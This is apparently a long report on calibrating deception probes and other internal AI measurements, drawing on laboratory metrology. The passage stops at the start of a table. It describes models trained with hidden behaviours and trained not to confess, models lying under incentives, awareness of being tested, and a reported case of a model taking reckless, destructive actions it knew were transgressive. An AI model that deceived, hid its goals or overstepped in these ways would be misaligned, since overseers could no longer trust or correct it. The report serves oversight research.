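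For 90 per cent of its alarms to be right, the probe would have to flag no more than about one honest reply in 9,000. Demonstrating such a low rate takes tens of thousands of honest test replies. Even a rate of 1 per cent is hard to estimate precisely with a small test set. If a laboratory sees three false alarms among 300 honest replies, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. The share of correct alarms could then be from 3 to 32 per cent. That range leaves out uncertainty in the base rate, which for deception is usually unknown.

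Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on the use. A reviewer who reads the flagged replies will find about one lie in every 11, compared with one in 1,000 when reading at random. That could make a probe very useful for monitoring, but a single alarm would be poor evidence against the dealer in a customer's complaint.

### When the probe finds nothing

Suppose a developer wants to support an absence claim by reporting that the probe found no deception, and an evaluator records no detections in 3,000 independent replies. The 95 per cent upper bound on the detection rate is then roughly three divided by the number of replies, or 0.1 per cent.

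The evaluator should be suspicious if "no detections" means no alarms at all. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe should have raised about 30 alarms even if every reply was honest. The absence of any alarms suggests that the probe isn't working as it did in testing, perhaps because an update has shifted the activations. It is more plausible that the probe raised some alarms and people checked each one and found no lies.

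In either case, the bound applies to the detection rate and not to the rate of deception. To get from one to the other, the evaluator has to divide by the sensitivity, the share of deceptive replies that the whole procedure detects:

| Sensitivity | Upper bound on the rate of deceptive replies |
|---|---|
| 97 per cent | 0.10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.20 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
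| Unknown | None |

The sensitivity is that of the probe and the reviewers combined. If the probe flags 97 per cent of lies and the reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those, the sensitivity is 78 per cent.

Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a sensitivity of 86 per cent on short prompts but under 1 per cent on very long ones. If 3,000 short prompts had produced no confirmed detections, that would put the rate of attacks below about 0.12 per cent. The same result from 3,000 very long prompts would be compatible with attacks in more than 11 per cent of them.

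The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 replies came from 30 conversations of 100 replies each, with a correlation of 0.1 between replies in the same conversation, the sample would carry as much information as about 275 independent replies, by a standard formula from survey statistics. The bound would then rise to about 1.1 per cent.

Chemists can measure sensitivity by adding a known amount of a substance to a clean sample. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory that screens animals for the steroid nandrolone prepares ten such samples close to the legal threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. It calculates from the scatter of the results that it should treat a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or above. An evaluator could similarly mix known lies into the 3,000 replies and count how many the procedure finds. However, a planted lie may look quite different in the activations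 from one the model came up with itself, whereas nandrolone is the same molecule whether or not a laboratory added it.

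## Tracing a reading back to an agreed reference

A laboratory that adds nandrolone to a clean sample can buy the steroid with a certificate of its purity. An evaluator who plants lies among honest replies has no such certificate, and deception has no unit of measurement. People will have to agree on a reference before the deception probe's reading of 0.6 can be traced to anything.

### References where there is no unit

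Mineralogists rank hardness on the Mohs scale, which runs from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond). A mineral that scratches fluorite (4) but not apatite (5) lies between them. The scale is only ordinal, but anyone with the ten minerals can use it. ISO's *Reference materials* (2024), a standard on how laboratories should use such materials, lists "establishing conventional scales" among their purposes. A set of replies that experts have ranked from plainly honest to plainly deceptive could provide such a scale for a probe's score.

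The reference can also be a procedure, as with Rockwell hardness, or a consensus value, such as the average result that several competent laboratories get for the same item. A consensus value still includes any error that all the laboratories share.

The closest guidance for verdicts is ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024). It covers materials whose certified property is a category, for example a leaf sample certified as silver maple. A species has no numerical value, so ISO considers metrological traceability, as the VIM defines it, "inapplicable". Instead, the producer documents an unbroken chain of qualitative comparisons, perhaps with a specimen that botanists already accept, and tells users how confident they can be in the category.

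ISO's final draft of the standard (2023) gives the example of a plastic that a laboratory identifies by its infrared spectrum, the pattern of infrared light it absorbs. The laboratory compares the spectrum with a reference and accepts the identification if four conditions hold:

- every peak lies within 3 cm⁻¹ of its counterpart (cm⁻¹ is the unit of the spectrum's horizontal axis);
- the relative heights of the peaks match within 5 per cent;
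- no peak of the reference is missing;
- the sample has no extra peaks.

Different substances can pass the same test, so the laboratory also needs to know where the raw material came from and how the manufacturer processed it. ISO calls this history provenance. A producer that relies on it should keep evidence for every step from the origin to the final package, and should also confirm the identity by other means. The spectrometer's readings are quantities and need calibration in the usual way.

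*International Standard ISO 33406* (Davis, Possolo and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard as guidance and leaves open whether requirements will follow as the field advances. A producer should check that every unit in a batch has the property (homogeneity) and keeps it over time (stability).

Those two checks are easier in AI than in chemistry. Copies of a model's weights are exactly identical, which anyone can confirm with a checksum, and the weights don't decay. The software that runs them changes, though, so occasional checks would still make sense. It is harder to show that a reference model or text has the property in question, and that an instrument responds to it as it would to a real case.

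### Models with planted behaviours

If researchers have deliberately trained a model to misbehave, its training record can serve as provenance. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained in each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that showed it mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

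They also confirmed the result independently, as ISO recommends for materials with a known history. They ran each of the 56 models through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and a language model scored the responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

A producer could therefore certify which faults the researchers planted and that they show up in tests, but not that the model has no others. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. A laboratory that wants to support a claim that a model lacks some property also needs a reference model without that property, and nobody can certify one from its training record alone.

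How a behaviour was planted strongly affected how easy it was to find. Averaged over all tools, the investigating agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so a certificate would have to state the training method as well as the behaviour.

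Sheshadri and colleagues have published the models, the training data and the code, along with smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. That makes the set easy to distribute, but it also lets developers tune their tools to it. Another drawback for the deception probe is that the labels apply to whole models, and a model with a secret loyalty to Russia still tells the truth about most things. A laboratory would have to label individual replies and show that the model believed otherwise when it lied. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such contrary beliefs in most existing test models.

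### Small networks with a known circuit

For circuits, researchers can specify the mechanism itself. A tool called Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The network does exactly what the program specifies, but most of its weights are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used such networks as blueprints and trained more realistic ones to compute the answer in the same way. The quantity they minimised in training was roughly

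loss = wrong answers + a × mismatch inside the circuit + b × leakage outside it

where a and b are weights. To measure the mismatch, they ran the network on two inputs and copied the value of one circuit component from one run into the other. They did the same in the blueprint and compared the outputs. An earlier method stopped there, which left a loophole: components outside the circuit could still do part of the work. The leakage term closes it by penalising any change in the output when those components receive values from another input. Training continued until the networks passed both tests on all validation examples.

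The collection contains 86 networks, one of which performs a simplified version of the task with Ann and Tom that Mahale used. Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and calculated how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Knowing the correct circuits helped to settle which of the two was better, since earlier comparisons had relied largely on uncertain circuits worked out by hand and had not found a significant difference.

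Even here the answer isn't completely certain, because some components outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set them to zero instead of copying in values from another input. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A certificate would have to name the type of intervention it holds for.

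The networks are free to download and reuse, and most took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card. But each performs one small task, and none of the tasks involves deception, so researchers can use the networks to test a circuit-finding method but not to calibrate a deception probe. A method that fails on them probably won't work on a large model, and even one that succeeds may not.

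### Public models with fixed test sets

A laboratory could also take an unmodified public model and certify a set of texts. DolusChat has 65,000 examples, each with instructions that contain facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. We can tell with certainty, or close to it, whether a reply contradicts those facts. But people or other models wrote the replies beforehand, so the model under test reads lies rather than telling them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) had the model produce its own pairs of replies instead, and obtained a verified pair for about 90 per cent of the prompts.

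They also fitted probes on two much smaller data sets and used them to flag lies in DolusChat. When the probe's training data didn't match the texts it was used on, false alarms could rise to impractical levels. A false alarm rate certified on one set of texts therefore doesn't carry over to another. By contrast, storing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in four bits instead of sixteen made no detectable difference to how much deception the probe missed.

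A public model and a set of texts are the easiest reference to distribute because they are just files. But the texts will eventually end up in the training data of newer models. This doesn't affect the public model, which is frozen, but it makes the texts less useful for calibrating a new commercial model. An institute could keep some of the texts secret, as NIST does with the data in its AITE programme.

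### From the dealer's assistant to the reference

None of these references is the model that the car dealer uses. A chain that connects the two might look like this, starting from the reading:

| Link | Possible today? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 0.6 is compared with the probe's threshold | Yes | Very small on stored text |
| The threshold is set on replies from a copy of the same model, in which a laboratory has planted lying | Yes, with access to the weights | **Weakest link:** planted lies may not produce the same scores as lies that arose in training |
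| The planted copy is compared with a public reference model made by the same recipe | Partly, since recipes exist | The same recipe may work differently on another model |
| The labels on the reference model's replies are compared with an agreed definition and labelling procedure | No | Nobody has agreed on either |

The chain ends in a reference set by convention, as the kilogram's once did. The final result should reflect the uncertainty in every link. Bilson and colleagues treat a series of data-processing steps as a traceability chain, and show how to pass on a probability for each category instead of a single category. If the labellers were 90 per cent sure of a label, this method would carry that uncertainty through to the threshold and to the verdict on the assistant's reply.

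### Planted lies and natural lies

Laboratory medicine treats the problem in the second link as one of commutability. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018) define a reference material's commutability by how closely results for the material agree with results for patients' samples when laboratories measure both by two or more procedures. To make a large batch, a producer has to pool blood from many donors and may add substances, freeze the material or freeze-dry it. *The evolving role of commutability in metrological traceability* warns that such changes can make a material unsuitable as a reference.

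Suppose two procedures, A and B, both correctly measure a patient's sample as 5.0. A freeze-dried reference material also has a true value of 5.0, but drying has affected a protein that only B is sensitive to, so B reads the material as 4.0. A technician who calibrates B with this material will multiply all its readings by 1.25. B will then wrongly report 6.25 for the patient's sample, even though the paperwork is complete and the chain of calibrations is unbroken.

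The same can happen to a probe. Suppose honest replies score 0 on average, planted lies 4, and natural lies (those nobody planted) 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of honest replies. It catches 95 per cent of planted lies, which is the sensitivity the certificate would state, but only 37 per cent of natural ones.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* provides some evidence on how large the gap might be. Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to deceive in one set of scenarios and only had an incentive to deceive in the other. A probe fitted on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 1.000 on new instructed lies but at best 0.893 on spontaneous ones. A probe fitted on spontaneous lies scored 0.934 on spontaneous lies and 0.980 on instructed ones.

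The gap was wider when the probes had to tell fabrications, omissions and honest replies apart. Probes fitted on instructed lies correctly classified only 16 per cent of the spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of the omissions. The experiment used one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous replies, but the result suggests that a producer should prefer spontaneous reference lies to instructed ones.

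Models can also lie more often, and in different ways, when they are instructed to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that, in a low-trust setting, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9 per cent of cases when lying was useful but not instructed, and in 88 per cent when it was instructed. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro were 53 and 86 per cent. Uninstructed lies also relied less on omission, coercion and invented policies. The instructed prompts contained a deceptive role and worked examples, which may explain part of these differences, but a reference made from such prompts would still contain too many lies of these kinds and too few of others.

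Neither study covers lying that a developer's training produced by accident, which is what a regulator would worry about most. The gap could be much wider than 0.1, since the probe that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt did hardly better than chance on trained lies, although those lies were also planted deliberately.

To test commutability properly, a laboratory would run at least two different probes on both the planted lies and confirmed natural lies. If the relation between the probes' scores is the same for both groups, the planted lies are a reasonable substitute, at least for those probes. Clinical chemists can get patients' samples from any hospital, but confirmed natural lies are scarce. Developers could collect them from incidents in which logs or other evidence show that the model had the correct information when it gave a false answer. Chemists can sometimes correct for a reference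 material that gives biased results with one or a few procedures, but they have to measure the bias first, which also requires natural samples.

A commutable reference would not correct a probe that responds to the wrong thing. JCTLM (2018), the international committee for traceability in laboratory medicine, stresses that besides sharing a common reference, each procedure must be selective enough for the substance it is meant to measure. A probe that responds to obedience instead of the property it is meant to measure fails that requirement, however carefully a laboratory calibrates it.

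### A new calibration for every model

A regulator usually can't avoid the second link by calibrating one probe on a public model and using it everywhere. The activation vector has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in the 70B version, so a w fitted to one can't be multiplied with an h from the other. Even if the lengths match, the entries have no shared meaning. Suppose one model represents lying as a large first entry and another as a large second entry. With w = (1, 0), the probe detects lies in the first model and something unrelated in the second.

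A laboratory could run the same texts through both models and fit a matrix M that converts the new model's activations into the old model's, so that

score = w · (Mh) + b

But M has errors of its own, and a matrix that works well for ordinary text may lose whatever distinguishes a lie. *Rift* reports a probe that worked across families of models, so transfer may be possible. The laboratory would still have to calibrate the result against known lies in the new model.

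An update to a model usually leaves the length of h unchanged, so the old probe still runs and gives plausible scores. This makes it easier to miss that it has gone wrong. Zeuner and Couvreur (2025), in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, compare such changes to the drift of a measuring instrument and call for verification before use and periodically afterwards. A shop scale drifts slowly, so an inspector can visit at fixed intervals. A model changes all at once when its developer releases a new version, so the new version is a better trigger than the calendar. Recalibration would then mean the following:

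1. Run the stored calibration replies through the new version and compare the scores with the old ones.
2. If lies and honest replies are still as well separated as before, reset the threshold. Otherwise, refit w and b.
3. Plant the lying again in a copy of the new version, because the old copy no longer represents the model in use.
4. Recalculate the uncertainty and issue a certificate that names the new version.

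Rerunning stored text takes little compute, but planting the lies again requires another round of training. A small update may not need all of this. Hollinsworth and colleagues fine-tuned their models and refitted the probe on the new activations, and the measured rate of undetected deception changed no more than it did between random seeds. But they had limited how far fine-tuning could change the models' behaviour, and a commercial developer may not do so.

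Their main method avoided the problem by feeding the new model's replies to the original model and scoring the original's activations. A regulator could do the same with a frozen public model without ever recalibrating. But the score would measure how the frozen model represents the text, so it could miss a lie that depends on information only the new model has.

### Comparing laboratories

Only a comparison between laboratories can reveal how much a result depends on who obtained it. For the deception probe, an organiser could send every participant the same model and the same replies, keep the labels secret, and proceed in rounds:

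- Everyone applies the same finished probe, which tests software and hardware.
- Everyone fits a probe on the same labelled examples, which adds the effect of the fitting procedure.
- Everyone chooses their own examples and settings under a common written protocol, which shows how much the protocol leaves open.

Suppose that five laboratories in the last round measure an AUROC twice each and get averages of 0.95, 0.93, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.95. Repeated runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation s_r of 0.01. With n runs per laboratory, the usual analysis is

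s_L² = variance of the laboratory averages − s_r² / n

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The variance of the averages is 0.0007, so the between-laboratory standard deviation s_L is about 0.025. The reproducibility standard deviation s_R, for a single run at a randomly chosen laboratory, is about 0.027. A laboratory that had only repeated its own measurements would have reported 0.01. The consensus value is 0.94, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.012. For verdicts on single replies, the organiser would instead report how often two laboratories agree.

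Commutability matters here as well. If laboratories disagree about planted lies, the planting itself may be the cause, and they might agree about natural ones. In *Recommendations for Setting a Criterion and Assessing Commutability of Sample Materials Used*, Sandberg, Fauskanger and colleagues show clinical laboratories how to decide whether a test material used in such comparisons is close enough to patients' samples.

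Government institutes have already tried something similar with behavioural tests. In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B for what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They noted that small differences in method could affect the results.

Most published comparisons of internal metrics are replications that nobody planned as a joint exercise. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold problem in the code for the Goldowsky-Dill probe because they tried to rebuild the probe, and an organised comparison could have exposed the problem sooner. Lan and colleagues mention a group, Second Look Research, that aims to replicate interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

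National metrology institutes have the experience to run such comparisons, and several work on AI. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) produced the framework for classifiers by Bilson and colleagues. It also published *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a guide that discusses metrics for interpretability, privacy and fairness. NIST, the US metrology institute, contributed to ISO 33406. MATHMET, the European metrology network for mathematics and statistics, has put uncertainty in machine learning on its research agenda.

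At the Swiss institute METAS, Zeuner and Couvreur are developing a test scheme for AI used in measurement. Its 15 steps cover the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence in each of five phases of a system's life. In September 2025 they knew of no public initiative to qualify AI applications for metrological systems.

One proposal is to build on TraCIM, a service of the German institute PTB that supplies test data for checking the software inside measuring systems. A similar service could send a laboratory unlabelled replies for a public model, compare the laboratory's verdicts with the secret labels, and certify the result.

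## Who takes the measurement and how much weight a regulator can give it

A laboratory can't apply a deception probe, even a well-calibrated one, without the model's activations. It can download the weights of a public Llama model and compute the activations itself. For most commercial models, the developer decides who sees anything besides the output, unless an authority has the power to require access.

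### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The last column shows how each applies to the car dealer's probe.

| Access | What an outsider gets | Use for the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | None; behavioural tests only |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations | Can compute the score, if the right layer is included |
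| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model through an interface, but can't copy the weights | Can also fit new probes and patch activations |
| White-box | Everything, including the weights | The same, on the outsider's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Can check whether the developer trained the model against the probe |

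A finished probe needs only one vector per token, so fairly limited access is enough to run it. Outside-the-box access provides separate information, such as the training history, that an evaluator can't get from the weights. Without that history, even an evaluator who has the weights can't tell whether a low score reflects honesty or evasion.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor who can see the model's activations can test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative from liberal users. If it can't, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to their politics. The test has limited value because a capable model will usually represent something the user has just told it, whether or not it panders. The classifier may also fail because it is too simple, even if the model does represent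 the user's politics.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. With it, auditors can query a system repeatedly and use the same test on models with different internals, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage is lost if the model recognises the test. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since black-box access may be necessary but not sufficient.

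Developers worry that wider access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and professional rules like those for financial auditors would add penalties for leaks. An interface that returns some combinations of weights and activations may still let someone reconstruct the weights. Returning only the probe's score would be safer, but then the auditor could not fit a second probe or find out what the first one detects.

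### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can request access, appoint independent experts, and fine a provider that refuses access, so the AI Office doesn't depend on a developer's voluntary cooperation.

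*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. That access would cover reading activations and activation patching. The Commission may request as much access as the provider's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

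The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that could record the tests. Otherwise the provider could read the test cases and train the next version on them. The article on access doesn't mention training data or earlier versions of a model. Employee-level access might include them, but a provider could dispute that.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Organisations that have tested the most capable models have often done so under agreements with developers, so the Commission may have few independent experts to choose from. A national metrology institute could probably show independence more easily but would have less experience with such models.

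Outside the AI Office's powers, developers mostly grant access voluntarily, and evaluators mostly test a model's behaviour rather than its internals. Seth and Sankarapu summarise the access agreements of 2024 and 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models and had some access to the internals of a subset. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit evaluators, worked mainly from outputs. FAR.AI, which attacks models' safeguards, had deeper access for particular tests. None of them routinely published internal measurements that another laboratory could repeat to support a regulatory claim.

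### Internal measurements in system cards

Developers can measure whatever they like, and they publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. For its recent cards, Anthropic used internal measurements to find transcripts worth reading and to support claims about what a model was aware of.

In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes monitoring activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, an automated system selected SAE features for concepts such as deception and distress. It flagged the transcripts on which a feature was at its 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. This kind of rule flags the top 1 per cent whether the model deceives often or never, so nobody can use the number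 of flags to compare two models.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Outputs alone could hardly support that claim of awareness, but the claim depends on how well Anthropic checked what its tools were detecting.

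The latest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the card measures whether the model knows it is being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 for Opus 5.5 and 35 for Mythos 5.1.

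Cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure make the true prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate to decide how far to discount the behavioural tests.

Cheema quotes the percentages without uncertainty intervals. If there were 1,000 independent transcripts per model, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a seven-point rise. But probes and SAEs usually have to be refitted for a new model, so the two percentages may have been measured with different instruments. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't released the weights. A developer could at least report the uncertainty in its measurements, as Kramár and colleagues did for their cyberattack probes.

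Internal readings don't seem to have driven the overall verdict on risk. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The November card includes a report by METR, but that report covers the model's capabilities, according to the table of contents of a commentary on the card (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

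A result that looks clear may rest on incomplete records. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) checked whether the stored records of AI agents' runs were complete enough to reconstruct the agents' decisions. Four sets of records that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1, and none would have let anyone replay a decision under changed conditions. The demonstration is small and used existing records, but the method usefully allows a verdict of "insufficient evidence". For a score like the one in the November card, a complete file would include the exact transcripts, the model version, the interpretability tools and the judge's instructions.

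### A protocol for outside reproduction

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an outside verifier repeats a developer's internal measurements. Their example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

| Element | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model reliably does a stated thing in a stated context, and the verifier can decide from its own test set whether it did |
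| Evidence | A probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal; activation patching that finds components whose removal reduces refusals; a comparison showing that the probe's pattern or the circuit emerged in safety training |
| Floors | AUROC of at least 0.95; a patching effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate; any positive difference after safety training |
| Reproduction | The verifier reruns the developer's published code in a secure enclave |
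| Compute | A limit fixed in advance, such as one day on one H100 chip |
| Publication | The verifier publishes a report whether or not it could reproduce the results |

The restriction on claims makes the pilot workable, but it excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because no test set can settle that. Yet Seth and Sankarapu argue for internal evidence mainly because of such claims of absence. Starting with a claim that people can check by other means is sensible, as long as nobody takes success there as proof that the method works for hidden objectives.

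The probe is also only indirect evidence for the claim. It shows that the model can recognise a request for weapons help, but a model can do that and still comply. A model probably learns to recognise the topic from text about weapons, long before safety training. The probe could then fail the before-and-after comparison even if the finished model refuses every time.

The 0.95 floor comes from published results on deception rather than refusal. A measured 0.97 can also be too uncertain to show that a probe meets the floor. The patching floor depends on an undefined "refusal-rate distribution". If this means the scatter between samples of prompts, the measured refusal rate of a model that refuses 98 per cent of the time has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points with 40 prompts and 0.7 with 400. The required effect shrinks from 3.3 points to about 1, so a developer could pass by using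 more prompts. Even if safety training changed nothing, noise alone would produce a positive difference about half the time.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) used a stricter rule for patching in its tests of how the small model Gemma 2 2B reads legal duties. A location in the network counted only if patching it restored clearly more of the correct answer than patching random locations did. In the test of whether a text expresses an obligation, two of the 26 layers passed, restoring 20 and 14 per cent against a threshold of 9. When Yoo changed the framing of the prompt, no location passed. The main test used only six pairs of prompts, but the results show a risk in the pilot, because a verifier who only reran the original code would confirm both layers without learning that neither passes when the prompt is reframed.

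A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer. The verifier can run tests in it without seeing the model's weights, and can get a cryptographic record of which weights and code the tests used. The record helps show that the developer hasn't substituted another model. NIST's work with OpenMined has a similar aim.

Rerunning the developer's code tests little more than repeatability. It would have reproduced the threshold mistake that Cooney and colleagues found in released probe code. The verifier should therefore also write its own version, and the compute limit has to allow enough for this. One H100 GPU can run a model with 70 billion parameters over roughly 200 million tokens in a day. Running a few thousand prompts for a probe would use little of that capacity. Patching each of about 5,000 attention heads (components that move information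 between tokens) on 100 prompts of 200 tokens would use about half of it.

Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching isn't feasible for models with more than 405 billion parameters, because running them in current enclaves adds prohibitive overhead. The before-and-after comparison requires the model as it was before safety training, which developers may refuse to share for competitive reasons. The pilot may therefore lose most of its second and third lines of evidence for the largest models.

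The three lines of evidence also overlap by design, because the comparison tracks the direction or circuit that the probe or patching has already identified. Suppose each line is four times as likely to pass if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent passes would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 64. If the third line repeats the first, the passes would multiply the odds by only 16, and if all three depend on the same badly chosen prompts, the factor could be as low as 4. Seth and Sankarapu chose three lines partly to make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

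If a developer passed, a regulator would know that a second party had obtained the same figures from the same weights, which is more than any system card offers. The duty to publish failures would also make selective reporting harder. But the protocol can't show whether the evidence separates good models from deceptive ones, because it doesn't include models with known faults.

They would like companies to be able to submit a machine-readable certificate by 2028, containing the AUROC, the patching effect and a code identifying the enclave. Their sketch of the certificate has no field for uncertainty, although elsewhere they ask for explicit uncertainty reporting.

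### How a reader can misuse internal evidence

Yoo's main experiment tested the step after measurement, when someone has to write a report on it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, wrote reports that interpreted passages from laws or policies, such as the AI Act, and cited evidence. Some of its evidence described what happened inside Gemma 2 2B when that model read the passage, including active SAE features with their labels.

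Combining 60 passages with ten kinds of evidence package gave 600 reports. As a control, one kind of package contained internal evidence from a different passage, and the report-writing model wasn't told. To help check the results, five human reviewers scored the reports for four of the ten kinds of package from 1 to 5, where a high score for misuse is bad.

| Evidence besides the passage | Correct | Grounded in the passage | Useful | Misuse |
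|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key excerpts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 control reports, 39 reached largely correct conclusions but misused irrelevant internal evidence. For example, one report was partly right about a Chinese rule on confidentiality and complaints, but cited evidence about transparency that belonged to another passage. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The model cited 96 per cent of the SAE features it received in the control and 93 per cent when the features belonged to the right case, so it seems to have barely checked their relevance.

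The figure of 39 is less precise than it looks. Every control report received the worst score for misuse, so the count depends entirely on which reports reviewers scored at least 4 for correctness. Two reviewers agreed only weakly about correctness on a sample of 20 cases (weighted kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed well about misuse (0.88). The package with both kinds of evidence was about seven times as long as the excerpts alone, so its slightly higher usefulness may come from its length.

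The auditor was a small model, and Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. Larger models might do better too. In one respect the task was easier than a deception audit, because the auditor could reach the right conclusion from the passage alone. An auditor judging whether a model is hiding something has no such text to rely on. An authority could run the same control on its own staff by occasionally giving them readings from another model and checking whether their verdict changes.

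### Whether full metrology is the wrong bar

One objection to these requirements is that regulators rarely demand so much. They accept documents, expert judgement and safety cases without a chain of calibrations behind every statement. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many AI laws may deliberately ask for a sound process because absolute verification is unattainable. Regulators also must decide what to do about models already in use, long before anyone agrees on a reference for deception. If they rejected every measurement without metrological traceability, they would have to reject most behavioural tests as well.

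A single bar for all evidence would be a mistake, as the objection says, but a number can get more trust than it deserves. An official can ask an expert why the dealer's assistant seems honest and judge the answer, while an AUROC of 0.97 looks as if someone has already answered such questions. A safety case helps because it shows how much depends on the number, and so how good the number has to be.

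Medicines regulators have a formal procedure for this kind of graded reliance. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a process in the body, such as a protein in urine that indicates kidney damage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies a biomarker for a particular purpose in drug development, called its context of use. Developers can then rely on it for that purpose without justifying it again. In 2018, for example, the FDA qualified a set of six urinary biomarkers to help detect kidney injury in early trials with healthy volunteers, alongside the traditional tests. The qualification doesn't cover replacing those tests or diagnosing patients.

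The more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence a regulator needs. It needs the most for a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome such as survival. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. More patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Similarly, a developer that trains a model until its deception score falls could lower the score without making the model less deceptive.

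The context of use for the dealer's probe might be "to select replies about a car's history for human review, in assistants built on version 3 of this model". The qualification would have to lapse with each new version of the model until someone repeated the tests, so an AI authority would have to review qualifications far more often than the FDA does.

### Three grades of reliance

A regulator could divide contexts of use into three grades.

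| | Screening signal | Corroboration | Sole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
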